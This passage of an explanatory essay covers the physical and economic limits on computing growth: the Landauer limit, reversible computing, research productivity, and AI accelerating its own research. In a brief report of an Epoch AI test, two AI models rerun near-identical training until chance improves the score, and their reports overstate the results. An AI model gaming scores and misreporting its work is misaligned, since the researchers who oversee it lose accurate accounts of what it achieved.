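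*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) cites an experiment that supports the formula. Physicists moved a microscopic bead into the same one of two wells, regardless of which it started in, and the heat released approached kT ln 2 as they moved it more slowly.

### How far real switches are from the limit

According to the chip industry's 2023 roadmap, a fast logic gate that drives three others uses 0.65 femtojoules (0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) each time it switches. This is about 230,000 times the Landauer limit, so the energy would have to halve about 18 times to reach it. That number ranges from 13 to 20 depending on what the energy figure includes, since Gurses lists published values from 0.032 femtojoules for a bare transistor to about 3 femtojoules for a practical circuit with its wiring.

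Under Dennard scaling, the energy of a switch falls with the cube of length, so six halvings of length would use up all 18 available halvings of energy and reduce the 45-nanometre gate spacing to 0.7 nanometres. If the voltage stays fixed, energy falls only in proportion to length, so it would take 18 halvings of length, which would shrink the spacing to about a thousandth of the width of a silicon atom. In either case, most of the 91 halvings of length down to the Planck length would save no energy.

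The roadmap doesn't project much progress along this path soon. It projects 0.40 femtojoules from 2028 and, in the 2024 edition, 0.33 femtojoules from 2033, which amounts to one halving in ten years. Designers can also save energy by using fewer switches per calculation, but IBM's newest process has also brought slow gains. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's "sub-1-nanometre" chip is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre chip of 2021, which is a doubling every six and a half years.

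### The practical floor for transistors

Practical circuits can't get down to the Landauer limit because they have to be reliable. A stored bit sits behind an energy barrier, and random heat can knock it over. With a barrier of height E, the chance of this at each attempt is roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, which makes the switch useless. To complete N operations without a thermal error, a switch needs a barrier of about

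E = kT ln N

A chip with 208 billion transistors, as many as Nvidia's GB300, performs about 7 × 10²⁷ switching operations in five years if each transistor switches 200 million times a second. The barrier then has to be about 64 kT, or 92 times the Landauer limit. Because the required barrier grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, a million times as many would add only 14 kT. Gurses uses a reference value of 71 kT, enough for a switch to run 10¹³ times a second for roughly the age of the universe. The roadmap's gate uses about 2,200 times as much.

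Physics requires only that the barrier exist, so a slow enough device could recover nearly all of the energy it uses. Ordinary transistors instead drain the charge to ground each time they switch, and the energy becomes heat.

Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum energy that chips of this ordinary kind need. They took a minimum of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch from earlier studies, which is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch each time, one multiplication takes 30 switches, but the circuits that control the multiplier could raise this to 3,000. Real chips have a lot of this overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle.

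Wires set a second limit. A centimetre of wire needs about as much charge per volt today as it did in 2007, however thin it is, so miniaturization saves energy only by making wires shorter. Lowering the voltage would help more, since energy is proportional to its square. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but so much current would leak that correcting the errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Ho and colleagues assume that practical chips need between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

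Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Adjusted for precision, that is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, or fewer than eight doublings. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so a gain of 40 times or 1,000 times would not be surprising. The upper end is optimistic, because it partly relies on reducing wire capacitance to as little as a tenth of today's level, and wire capacitance has not fallen for years.

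If chips were free and 207 times more energy-efficient, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper at today's electricity prices. That is about eleven doublings of price-performance, after which ordinary transistors could not improve it further.

### The same floor at every size

Gurses tests the link between size and energy more directly by counting what he calls control operations. A control operation sets one two-valued property of matter to a value chosen in advance, whatever its value was before. A logic gate that overwrites its output performs one, and a device that takes an atom from a vapour and puts it in a chosen place performs at least one. Moving an object between two known places doesn't count, because the move can be undone without losing information.

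Energy use per operation barely improved before electronics. Counting the fuel burned to generate electricity, Gurses estimates 12 joules per operation for an abacus, 2.2 for a 1913 mechanical calculator and 3.2 for ENIAC, the electronic computer of the 1940s. The abacus figure assumes the speed of a 1946 champion, so it is only a rough guide to earlier centuries. Still, the pattern matches the break Nordhaus found in the cost of computing.

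Since 1950, the energy of a single switch has fallen by 11.7 powers of ten, from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ joules in a vacuum tube to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. To see how much of this came from miniaturization, Gurses compares an early transistor, which had 10-micrometre features and ran at 5 to 15 volts, with a modern one, which has features of about 20 nanometres and runs at 0.7 volts.

| Source of the fall in energy per switch | Powers of ten |
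|---|---|
| Lower capacitance from smaller features | 2.7 |
| Lower voltage | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| From the vacuum tube to the early transistor | 6.3 to 7.3 |
| Total | 11.7 |

The first two rows give 4.4 to 5.4 powers of ten, or about five. Gurses regards this as an upper estimate, since voltage and the gate insulation's thickness stopped shrinking before the other features did. But the step from tube to transistor also made the device much smaller, and his method can't separate that from the change in how it worked. The share due to size is therefore uncertain in both directions. The estimate still shows that more than half of the improvement came with a single change of technology, which nobody can repeat by shrinking transistors.

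His main argument is that further miniaturization can't lower the minimum heat released by resetting a bit. Resetting a random bit removes k ln 2 of entropy, whether the bit is the position of a boulder or an atom, or the spin of a nucleus. The minimum heat is therefore kT ln 2 at all of Barrow's levels, including the top one. Miniaturization has so far brought real devices closer to this minimum.

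This follows from the second law of thermodynamics and is hard to dispute for operations that erase information. Gurses notes the exception, which is that smaller parts might have a way to dispose of entropy that larger parts lack. The argument covers only energy, so smaller parts might still be worth having because they hold more data in a given space or shorten the distance signals travel.

Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, show that energy use doesn't depend on size alone. They are 20 to 30 nanometres wide, similar to the features on a chip, yet they use only about 32 times the Landauer limit per bit of genetic instructions. The roadmap's gate uses 7,000 times as much energy as a ribosome. The comparison is loose, because a ribosome is very slow and copying from a template requires no minimum energy per bit.

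Cooling a computer saves less energy than it seems to, because refrigeration takes energy too. Including refrigeration, erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that finally receive the heat. In deep space, where heat could be radiated into a sky at 2.7 kelvins, this minimum would be 110 times lower than at room temperature. That would allow about seven more halvings of the energy per bit, but it would require enormous radiators.

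### The energy of confinement

While the thermal floor stays put, another energy rises as parts shrink. In quantum mechanics, confining a particle to a length l gives it a momentum of about ħ/l, and therefore kinetic energy. For a slow particle of mass m, this is

E = ħ²/(2ml²)

so each halving of length quadruples the energy. For a massless particle, or for any particle confined tightly enough to move at nearly the speed of light, it is

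E = ħc/l

and each halving doubles it. At the Planck length,

E = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 3.0 × 10⁸) / (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵) ≈ 2 × 10⁹ joules

which is about the energy of half a tonne of TNT, for one particle.

| Length in metres | Particle | Confinement energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Electron | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Electron | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 200 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | Proton or neutron | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁹ |
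| 10⁻¹⁸ | Massless | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10¹³ |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | Massless | 2 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |

These values are rough, and hard walls around the particle would raise some of them about tenfold. An electron's confinement energy equals the room-temperature Landauer limit when the electron is confined to 1.5 nanometres. The gate spacing of a "3-nanometre" chip would reach that size after only five halvings.

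Whether a computer uses up this energy depends on where it goes. A switch that drains its barrier at every operation turns the energy into heat. When an atom is placed in a crystal, the energy stays in the bonds that hold the atom there, and a nucleus stores the energy of its protons and neutrons in the same way. Some operations, such as setting the spin of a nucleus, don't need this energy at all because they don't squeeze anything. Gurses therefore treats the two billion joules as a model value, not as the minimum energy needed to compute at the Planck scale.

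If a Planck-sized switch lost its energy with each operation, humanity's entire energy supply, about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, would power fewer than 10,000 operations a second. ENIAC did 5,000 ten-digit additions a second. If the switch recovered its energy, it would have to lose less than one part in 3 × 10²⁴ per operation to use less energy than the gate in the 2023 roadmap. No law of physics forbids that, but it is an extreme requirement for a machine that nobody can describe. Gurses knows of no two-valued property of space-time that a civilization could set. That much energy in so small a space would also form a black hole, so the switch would share the problems of black-hole computers.

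### Computing without erasing

The main reply to these arguments is reversible computing. If a computer never erases anything, the Landauer limit doesn't apply, and the energy in its switches can go back to the power supply.

Every step then has to keep enough information to be undone. One suitable gate acts on three bits, leaving the first two alone and flipping the third if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the 0.

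A long calculation built this way fills its memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to remove them without erasing any information. The computer runs the calculation, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backward, leaving only the input and the answer.

This takes twice as many steps and a great deal of memory. A computer can save memory by keeping only some intermediate states, called checkpoints, and recomputing the others, but the number of steps then grows quickly. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) explains that each extra checkpoint doubles the length of calculation a computer can complete without erasing data, but nearly triples the work. With 21 checkpoints, Bennett's method needs 3.5 billion moves for a calculation of about a million segments, or more than 3,000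 moves per segment.

Real reversible steps also lose some energy, so erasing now and then can use less energy overall. Suppose that memory holds four checkpoints, a reversible move uses one unit of energy, and erasing a checkpoint uses eight. Erasing after every segment uses nine units per segment. The best schedule makes nine reversible moves to advance four segments and then erases once, which uses 17 units, or 4.25 per segment. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that long calculations of this kind always use the least energy when run as a series of reversible blocks with one erasure after each. Limited memory therefore makes some erasure worthwhile, even in a computer designed to avoid it.

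Speed is the next cost. An ordinary circuit loses CV²/2 each time it charges a wire, however slowly it runs. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss when the voltage rises gradually over a time T:

E = (RC/T) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the path. If T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the ordinary one, and doubling T halves it again. This can't go on forever, because transistors leak current the whole time, so beyond some point a slower circuit wastes more. Such circuits also need about twice as many transistors and several carefully timed power supplies, which have losses of their own.

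Thornton adds that when a circuit of this type erases a bit, it can't recover the charge, so it loses the full CV² rather than just kT ln 2. Avoiding erasure therefore starts to save energy when the energy used per bit is still about a million times the Landauer limit, which makes reversible logic more relevant to present-day chips.

Smaller parts would still help a reversible chip by reducing its capacitance. Capacitance appears twice in Thornton's formula, so halving it cuts the energy loss to a quarter if everything else stays the same. But the formula describes wires and transistors, which are made of atoms, so it gives no reason to expect savings below the atomic scale.

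Finally, correcting errors takes energy because it reintroduces erasure. This energy is negligible if errors are rare, but very small switches may be unreliable. Gurses estimates that an electron in an atom-sized switch would tunnel through its barrier about once in seven attempts. Error correction can take a lot of energy, as it does in quantum computers. Their gates are reversible, but they have to reset some of their quantum bits in every round of error correction. Gurses estimates that Google's Willow processor, counting the whole apparatus, uses 6 × 10⁻⁴ joules per reset, more than a vacuum tube used per switch in 1950.

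### What reversible hardware has shown

In August 2025 the London company Vaire tested a reversible chip called Ice River. It used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank, who now works at Vaire, says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that oscillates. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a clock rate of 500 megahertz and a 1.41-fold energy saving for the chip's adder, which agrees with the 30 percent. A simple array of capacitors saved more, 1.77-fold, but simulations had predicted a factor of two.

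This shows that energy recovery works on a chip, but the saving is half of one halving. The logic was also deliberately simple. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put more of its effort into the resonator, the part that recycles the energy. *ZettaLith*, a 2025 design study for an AI accelerator, rejects Vaire's approach because the accelerator needs dense circuits and the resonator is 34 micrometres across. About 90,000 transistors would fit in that space at the H100's density.

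FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of a 4,000-fold gain, or about twelve halvings, and a plan for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, Vaire's website listed no results from a second chip.

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. Gurses cites measurements of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction and about 10⁻²⁰ joules per gate for reversible logic at 4.2 kelvins. Refrigeration multiplies these figures by at least 70, by about 230 in large helium plants and by up to 10,000 in small coolers. Even so, the totals are between 6 and 6,500 times lower than the energy used by the roadmap's transistor gate. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit at −269 °C to flip. Including refrigeration by a large helium plant, that would be about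 16 times the limit at room temperature. These results are for single components, not complete computers.

Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, calls the approach "The Only Future for General Digital Computing", and Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* also argues that progress beyond the thermal limits would require it. They are probably right about the physics, but buyers would also have to accept slower chips. If a reversible version of the H100 ran at half speed and used half the energy per operation, it would take two of them to match one ordinary H100. The electricity cost would fall from $3,000 to $1,500, but the hardware cost would rise from $30,000 to $60,000. Slowing down saves money only when electricity costs more than the chips, so at constant electricity prices, chips would first have to become more than ten times cheaper. Data centres limited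 by their power supply, as some are, might accept the trade sooner.

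## Can investment, research and AI keep growth accelerating?

Chip makers will switch to reversible logic only if it is profitable, and money has also determined how fast ordinary chips have improved. Each generation of transistors has required more engineers and a more expensive factory than the one before, so the trend can last only while someone keeps paying for both. If computers took over the engineers' work, growth might follow a different curve because it would have a different cause.

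### The research effort behind Moore's law

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth, and hiring more of them makes growth faster. Bloom and colleagues based the growth rate on the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, which is 35 percent a year on a logarithmic scale. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share of spending at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to convert it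 into the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. This means each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

The estimated rise in research effort ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how broadly spending is defined. Intel's own research effort, narrowly defined, rose 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the growth of a company that had only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so 18 times as many people may not do 18 times as much useful research. Even if duplication halved the growth rate of effective effort, productivity would still have fallen about fourfold. Missing records from the early years could exaggerate the decline, but they would explain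 all of it only if the 1971 estimate were 18 times too low.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether this is surprising. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a much bigger step than going from one to two times, so it need not take the same number of people. Measured in transistors, researchers have become much more productive. Over the 43 years of the study, the number of transistors that each doubling adds to a chip rose about three million-fold, while research effort rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues agree that their definition is a convention, and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

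For long-range extrapolation, though, doublings are the right unit. The 91 halvings of length down to the Planck length amount to 182 doublings of density on a flat chip. If each doubling took 14 percent more researchers than the last, the final one would take about 40 billion times as many as the industry has now, far more than the world's eight billion people.

A new technology might make progress easier again, as Kurzweil's succession of paradigms suggests. Bloom and colleagues tested a similar idea for the whole American economy, that new product lines could keep overall research productivity steady even if research became harder within every line. They found that research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. A successor to the transistor could still be an exception, but new inventions have not generally made up for the growing difficulty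 of improving old ones.

### The price of a factory

Factories have become more expensive too. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's 2004 remark that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years, a pattern sometimes called Moore's second law. Costs have risen more slowly since then. A leading factory cost two or three billion dollars in 2004, and doubling every three years would have raised that to about $400 billion by 2026. In 2024, TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. That is about one doubling every six years, without adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size and building in the United States is expensive.

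Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. Suppose that each new factory processes as many wafers as the last, that its cost doubles every six years and that transistor density doubles every three. After six years, a new factory makes four times as many transistors for twice the money, so each dollar spent on it yields twice as many. That six-year doubling time is close to the seven years that transistors per dollar took to double between Nvidia's P100 and GB300. If factory costs had kept doubling every three years, the higher density would have brought no savings.

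Investors can keep funding more expensive chip factories for a long time, but not indefinitely. If the world economy grows 3 percent a year and the cost of a factory keeps doubling every six years, then in about a century one factory will cost as much as the whole world produces in a year.

### A model of research and growth

A small extension of Sandberg's rule puts research effort into the growth equation. Let A be the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S the research effort. Then

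growth rate of A = k × S / A^h

where k is a constant and h measures how quickly improvements get harder. (Sandberg's φ is 1 − h.) If h is zero, a doubling always takes the same amount of research. If h is positive, each doubling takes 2^h times as much as the last, and if it is negative, progress makes further progress easier.

With a fixed number of researchers, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + h × g₀ × t)^(1/h)

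where g₀ is the initial growth rate. This is the same family of curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted, with h in place of their L, so growth is hyperbolic if h is negative. But their negative values of L don't prove that improvements got easier, because research effort was growing for much of the period.

If effort grows at a constant rate n and h is positive, the growth rate of A settles at n/h. If A grew faster than that, the difficulty would rise faster than the effort and slow A's growth again. A permanent increase in n therefore raises the growth rate once, after which growth is exponential again. The result would look like the two-piece curve that fitted the historical record slightly better than the hyperbola.

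The figures of Bloom and colleagues give h a value of about 0.19, since effort grew 6.7 percent a year while transistors per chip grew 35 percent. With that value, the model shows how much Moore's law owes to hiring:

- If effort had stopped growing and the next doubling still took two years, ten doublings would take 39 years instead of 20, and thirty would take about 770 years instead of 60.
- If effort grew only 1 percent a year, the doubling time would eventually settle at 13 or 14 years.

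Computers could change this by doing the research themselves. If S is proportional to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−h). Growth is then hyperbolic for any h below 1, even though improvements keep getting harder.

| Who does the research | Slowing growth | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | h > 0 | h = 0 | h < 0 |
| A number of people that grows exponentially | – | h > 0, in the long run | h ≤ 0 |
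| Computers whose research output rises in proportion to A | h > 1 | h = 1 | h < 1 |

The measured value of 0.19 is far below 1, and even the figure for Intel alone would raise it only to about 0.4. In this model, handing the research over to computers would therefore turn a trend that needs constant hiring into hyperbolic growth. That conclusion depends on progress requiring only research effort.

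### Yudkowsky's series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his work on the risks of artificial intelligence, made a similar argument in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes its opening, which begins with the claim that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky restates this as doubling every two years of work, and then every two subjective years of work. The three statements are equivalent as long as people do the work. But if the researchers are AIs running on the chips they improve, a chip that is twice as fast lets them do two years' work in one year.

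Suppose that AIs have just reached human speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

In *Upload subjective time, baby universes, quantum Moore's law*, a 1997 mailing-list post, Porter worked out what happens if speed instead stops rising at a million times the human level. Reaching that limit takes about twenty doublings, or forty subjective years. Porter first says the series would reach infinity in four years, but then adds up 1 + 1/2 + ... and gets just under two. The second sum leaves out the first doubling, which takes two years because the AIs are still working at human speed. With that doubling included, reaching the limit takes about two minutes less than four years.

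A ceiling makes almost no difference to the timing, because the first four doublings take up three years and nine months of the four years and the rest fit into the last three months. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on what happens while the AIs are less than 16 times as fast as people.

Porter thought the limits of atomic matter would cap computing power, but wondered whether a civilization could keep increasing it by creating new universes and filling them with processors. Under his guesses, computing power would then double every 30 million years.

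Yudkowsky assumes that researchers working at a constant speed would produce a constant doubling time. The record doesn't show whether this is true, because the number of researchers rose 18-fold and their computers improved every year. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he considers how much the better computers mattered. He doubts that progress at Intel would fall back to its old pace if the engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or become ten times as fast if they received computers from ten years in the future in sealed boxes. His doubt is plausible, and it separates his argument from Kurzweil's feedback, in which computers are tools for human engineers. Faster tools speed up only part of an engineer's day, whereas the faster minds in Yudkowsky's argument would do all of their thinking faster.

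### What would not speed up

Chip development takes physical work as well as thinking. A wafer takes about three months to pass through a leading factory, so engineers who change a manufacturing step often wait that long to see the result. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. Faster minds might plan better experiments and need fewer of them, or find ways to build factories more quickly, but they can't make concrete set or crystals grow a million times faster.

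The table shows how much this matters. It starts when AIs reach human speed, with a doubling time of two years.

| Assumption | Time for 20 doublings | The formula becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers keep the doubling time at two years | 40 years | never |
| Yudkowsky's series | 4 years | 4 years |
| Each doubling also takes 14 percent more research | 4.7 years | 4.7 years |
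| The same, but better chips supply more AIs instead of faster ones | 8.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 14 percent more research, with half the weight on a fixed supply of experiments | 10.3 years | 10.5 years |
| Yudkowsky's series, but half a year of each doubling cannot be shortened | 13 years | never |

Increasing research difficulty alone barely delays the outcome. The row about more AIs is more realistic for current hardware, which gains cores rather than clock speed. Because a larger team duplicates some of its work, the calculation assumes that twice as many AIs achieve only 1.4 times as much.

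More importantly, the last two rows lead to different kinds of growth. If experiments have half the weight, enough thinking can always make up for too few of them, so growth is slower than in Yudkowsky's series but still hyperbolic. If some part of every doubling takes a fixed time, nothing can shorten that part. The doubling time then levels off at about half a year, and growth ends up exponential. The same effect limits how much a program can be sped up when some of its steps have to run in sequence.

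The second description seems closer to the truth for hardware, because somebody eventually has to build a factory and make the chips. The choice isn't obvious, though, since better simulations have replaced some physical experiments in the past, which favours the first. AIs could shorten the fixed part by redesigning factories, but the series would add up to a finite date only if that part shrank towards zero.

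Energy is another constraint. If the AI researchers used 19 megawatts at the start, less than many data centres use, running them a million times faster on equally efficient chips would take 19 terawatts, about as much as humanity uses. Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for ordinary chips to become 200 times more efficient. That would reduce the demand to 95 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large nuclear reactors, which nobody could build in the last three months of a four-year series.

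### Is AI already accelerating research?

Yudkowsky's argument was hypothetical in 1996, but AI now does part of the research on AI. The best measurement of its effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

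METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

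Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution of the speed-up to AI. The speed-up itself is better supported. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation untenable.

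A year of growth at twice the old rate doesn't show that the rate will double again. It could be the start of hyperbolic growth or a single change from one exponential to another, and the historical record of computing is ambiguous in the same way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This favours continued acceleration in the short run, but a year is very short compared with the trends in chips.

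Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce this effect. The calculation has three steps:

1. Better algorithms and more training computation both improve models. If only the algorithms advance faster, they have to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
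2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't grow any faster, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the required gain to perhaps 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain, which fits surprisingly well. Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain is like having ten days for every day that passes, which is much more valuable than a team ten times as large.

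In Yudkowsky's argument, making researchers twice as fast halves the doubling time. Cotra estimates that halving it takes researchers who are ten times as fast. If hardware research followed Cotra's rule, and each doubling of computing power doubled the researchers' speed, Yudkowsky's series of doubling times would add up to between ten and eleven years instead of four. This is almost the same as the total in the row for a fixed supply of experiments, partly because both calculations give experiments half the weight.

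Cotra also says that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is possible, but in the same model the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new rate.

### Can AI invent what it needs?

For the feedback to run without people, AI has to come up with new methods as well as carry out instructions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and asked them for a new way to improve a model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

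GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much its method slowed training. Its approach seems to have copied older ones. Claude Fable 5 found no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still didn't match the human method's gain, so carrying out the idea was difficult too.

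*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar split between engineering and research. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These results are compatible with METR's. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can make a human researcher much faster without being able to replace one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents at OpenAI do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. Tasks that are hard to automate then take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. But three research questions are a small sample, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models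 would have a year earlier. The tests are good evidence that people were still necessary in 2026, but only weakly indicate how long that will last.

### From better software to better chips

All of this concerns software. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so such an acceleration can happen while chips improve at their usual rate. The same is true of the 13-fold annual fall in the price of a benchmark score.

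AI has also helped design chips, with more modest results. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used the system for several generations of its TPU. Markov, who had earlier surveyed the limits to computation, disputed the comparison and argued that existing software did the job as well or better. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU.

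Whoever is right about the 2021 system, arranging blocks is one step in a process that takes years. Suppose a new chip takes three years, two for design and one for manufacturing. If AI made design ten times as fast, the whole process would take 1.2 years, making it 2.5 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only three times as fast. A better layout also helps engineers use the transistors they have, whereas continuing Moore's law requires smaller ones, which come from new materials and manufacturing equipment. Experiments for that kind of research take place in a factory instead of on a computer.

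### Forecasts of task time horizons

The best-known recent forecasts of superexponential growth are about a different quantity, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate. In 2025, METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, drew on forecasts that gave substantial weight to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

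A time horizon, unlike a number of transistors, could be infinite. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, even if its speed and memory were ordinary. Doublings might also get easier as the horizon grows, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many.

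The criticism was mostly about the specific curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that the forecasters had given weak reasons for the curve and that it fitted METR's earlier data poorly. The formula also largely determines the answer. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 10 × d months. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. Assuming 5 percent instead would double the wait to 90 months, so the assumed percentage matters far more than what the models can do at the start.

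Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. At the old rate, those four doublings would have taken until the middle of 2027. This is evidence against a constant doubling time of seven months, but a single switch to a shorter constant doubling time would explain it as well as a hyperbola would. Measuring longer horizons could help distinguish these two explanations, but METR said that 16 hours was already near the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

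Even if the time horizon did grow hyperbolically, chip performance wouldn't necessarily do the same. Better training can let a model handle longer tasks on the same hardware, and the time horizon doesn't measure how much computation a task takes. Longer horizons would affect hardware progress only indirectly, by letting AI do more of the research on chips, and the resulting designs would still have to be manufactured.

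## How the assumptions change the date

The date when computing reaches a physical limit depends on where computing stands now, how far away the limit is and, most of all, how the doubling time changes along the way. With the same starting computer and the same limit, one growth curve reaches the limit in 29 years, another reaches it in 231, and a third never reaches it.

### A one-kilogram computer today

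Nvidia sells a small desktop computer for AI, the DGX Spark, with almost the same mass and volume as Lloyd's ultimate laptop (1.2 kilograms and 1.1 litres). Nvidia gives its speed as up to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. This is a theoretical peak, doubled by a feature that skips multiplications by zero. Without that feature, the peak is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per kilogram.

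Lloyd counts changes to single bits, so the units need converting. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 switches. That brings the DGX Spark to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ elementary operations per second per kilogram, or roughly 10¹⁶. The number of doublings to Lloyd's limit is then

log₂(5.4 × 10⁵⁰ / 10¹⁶) = log₂(5.4 × 10³⁴) ≈ 115.4

The date also depends on the present doubling time. Two years is a convenient choice, but it is the doubling time for transistors on a chip, and operations per kilogram may grow faster or slower.

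### Adding up the doubling times

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general method for finding the date. Suppose that a quantity A grows at a rate f(A), which depends only on its present level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the small gains gives the time to climb from A₀ to A′:

t = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to A′

If we count progress in doublings, this becomes simpler. Let D(n) be the doubling time after n doublings. The time to complete N doublings is

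t = ∫ D(n) dn, from 0 to N

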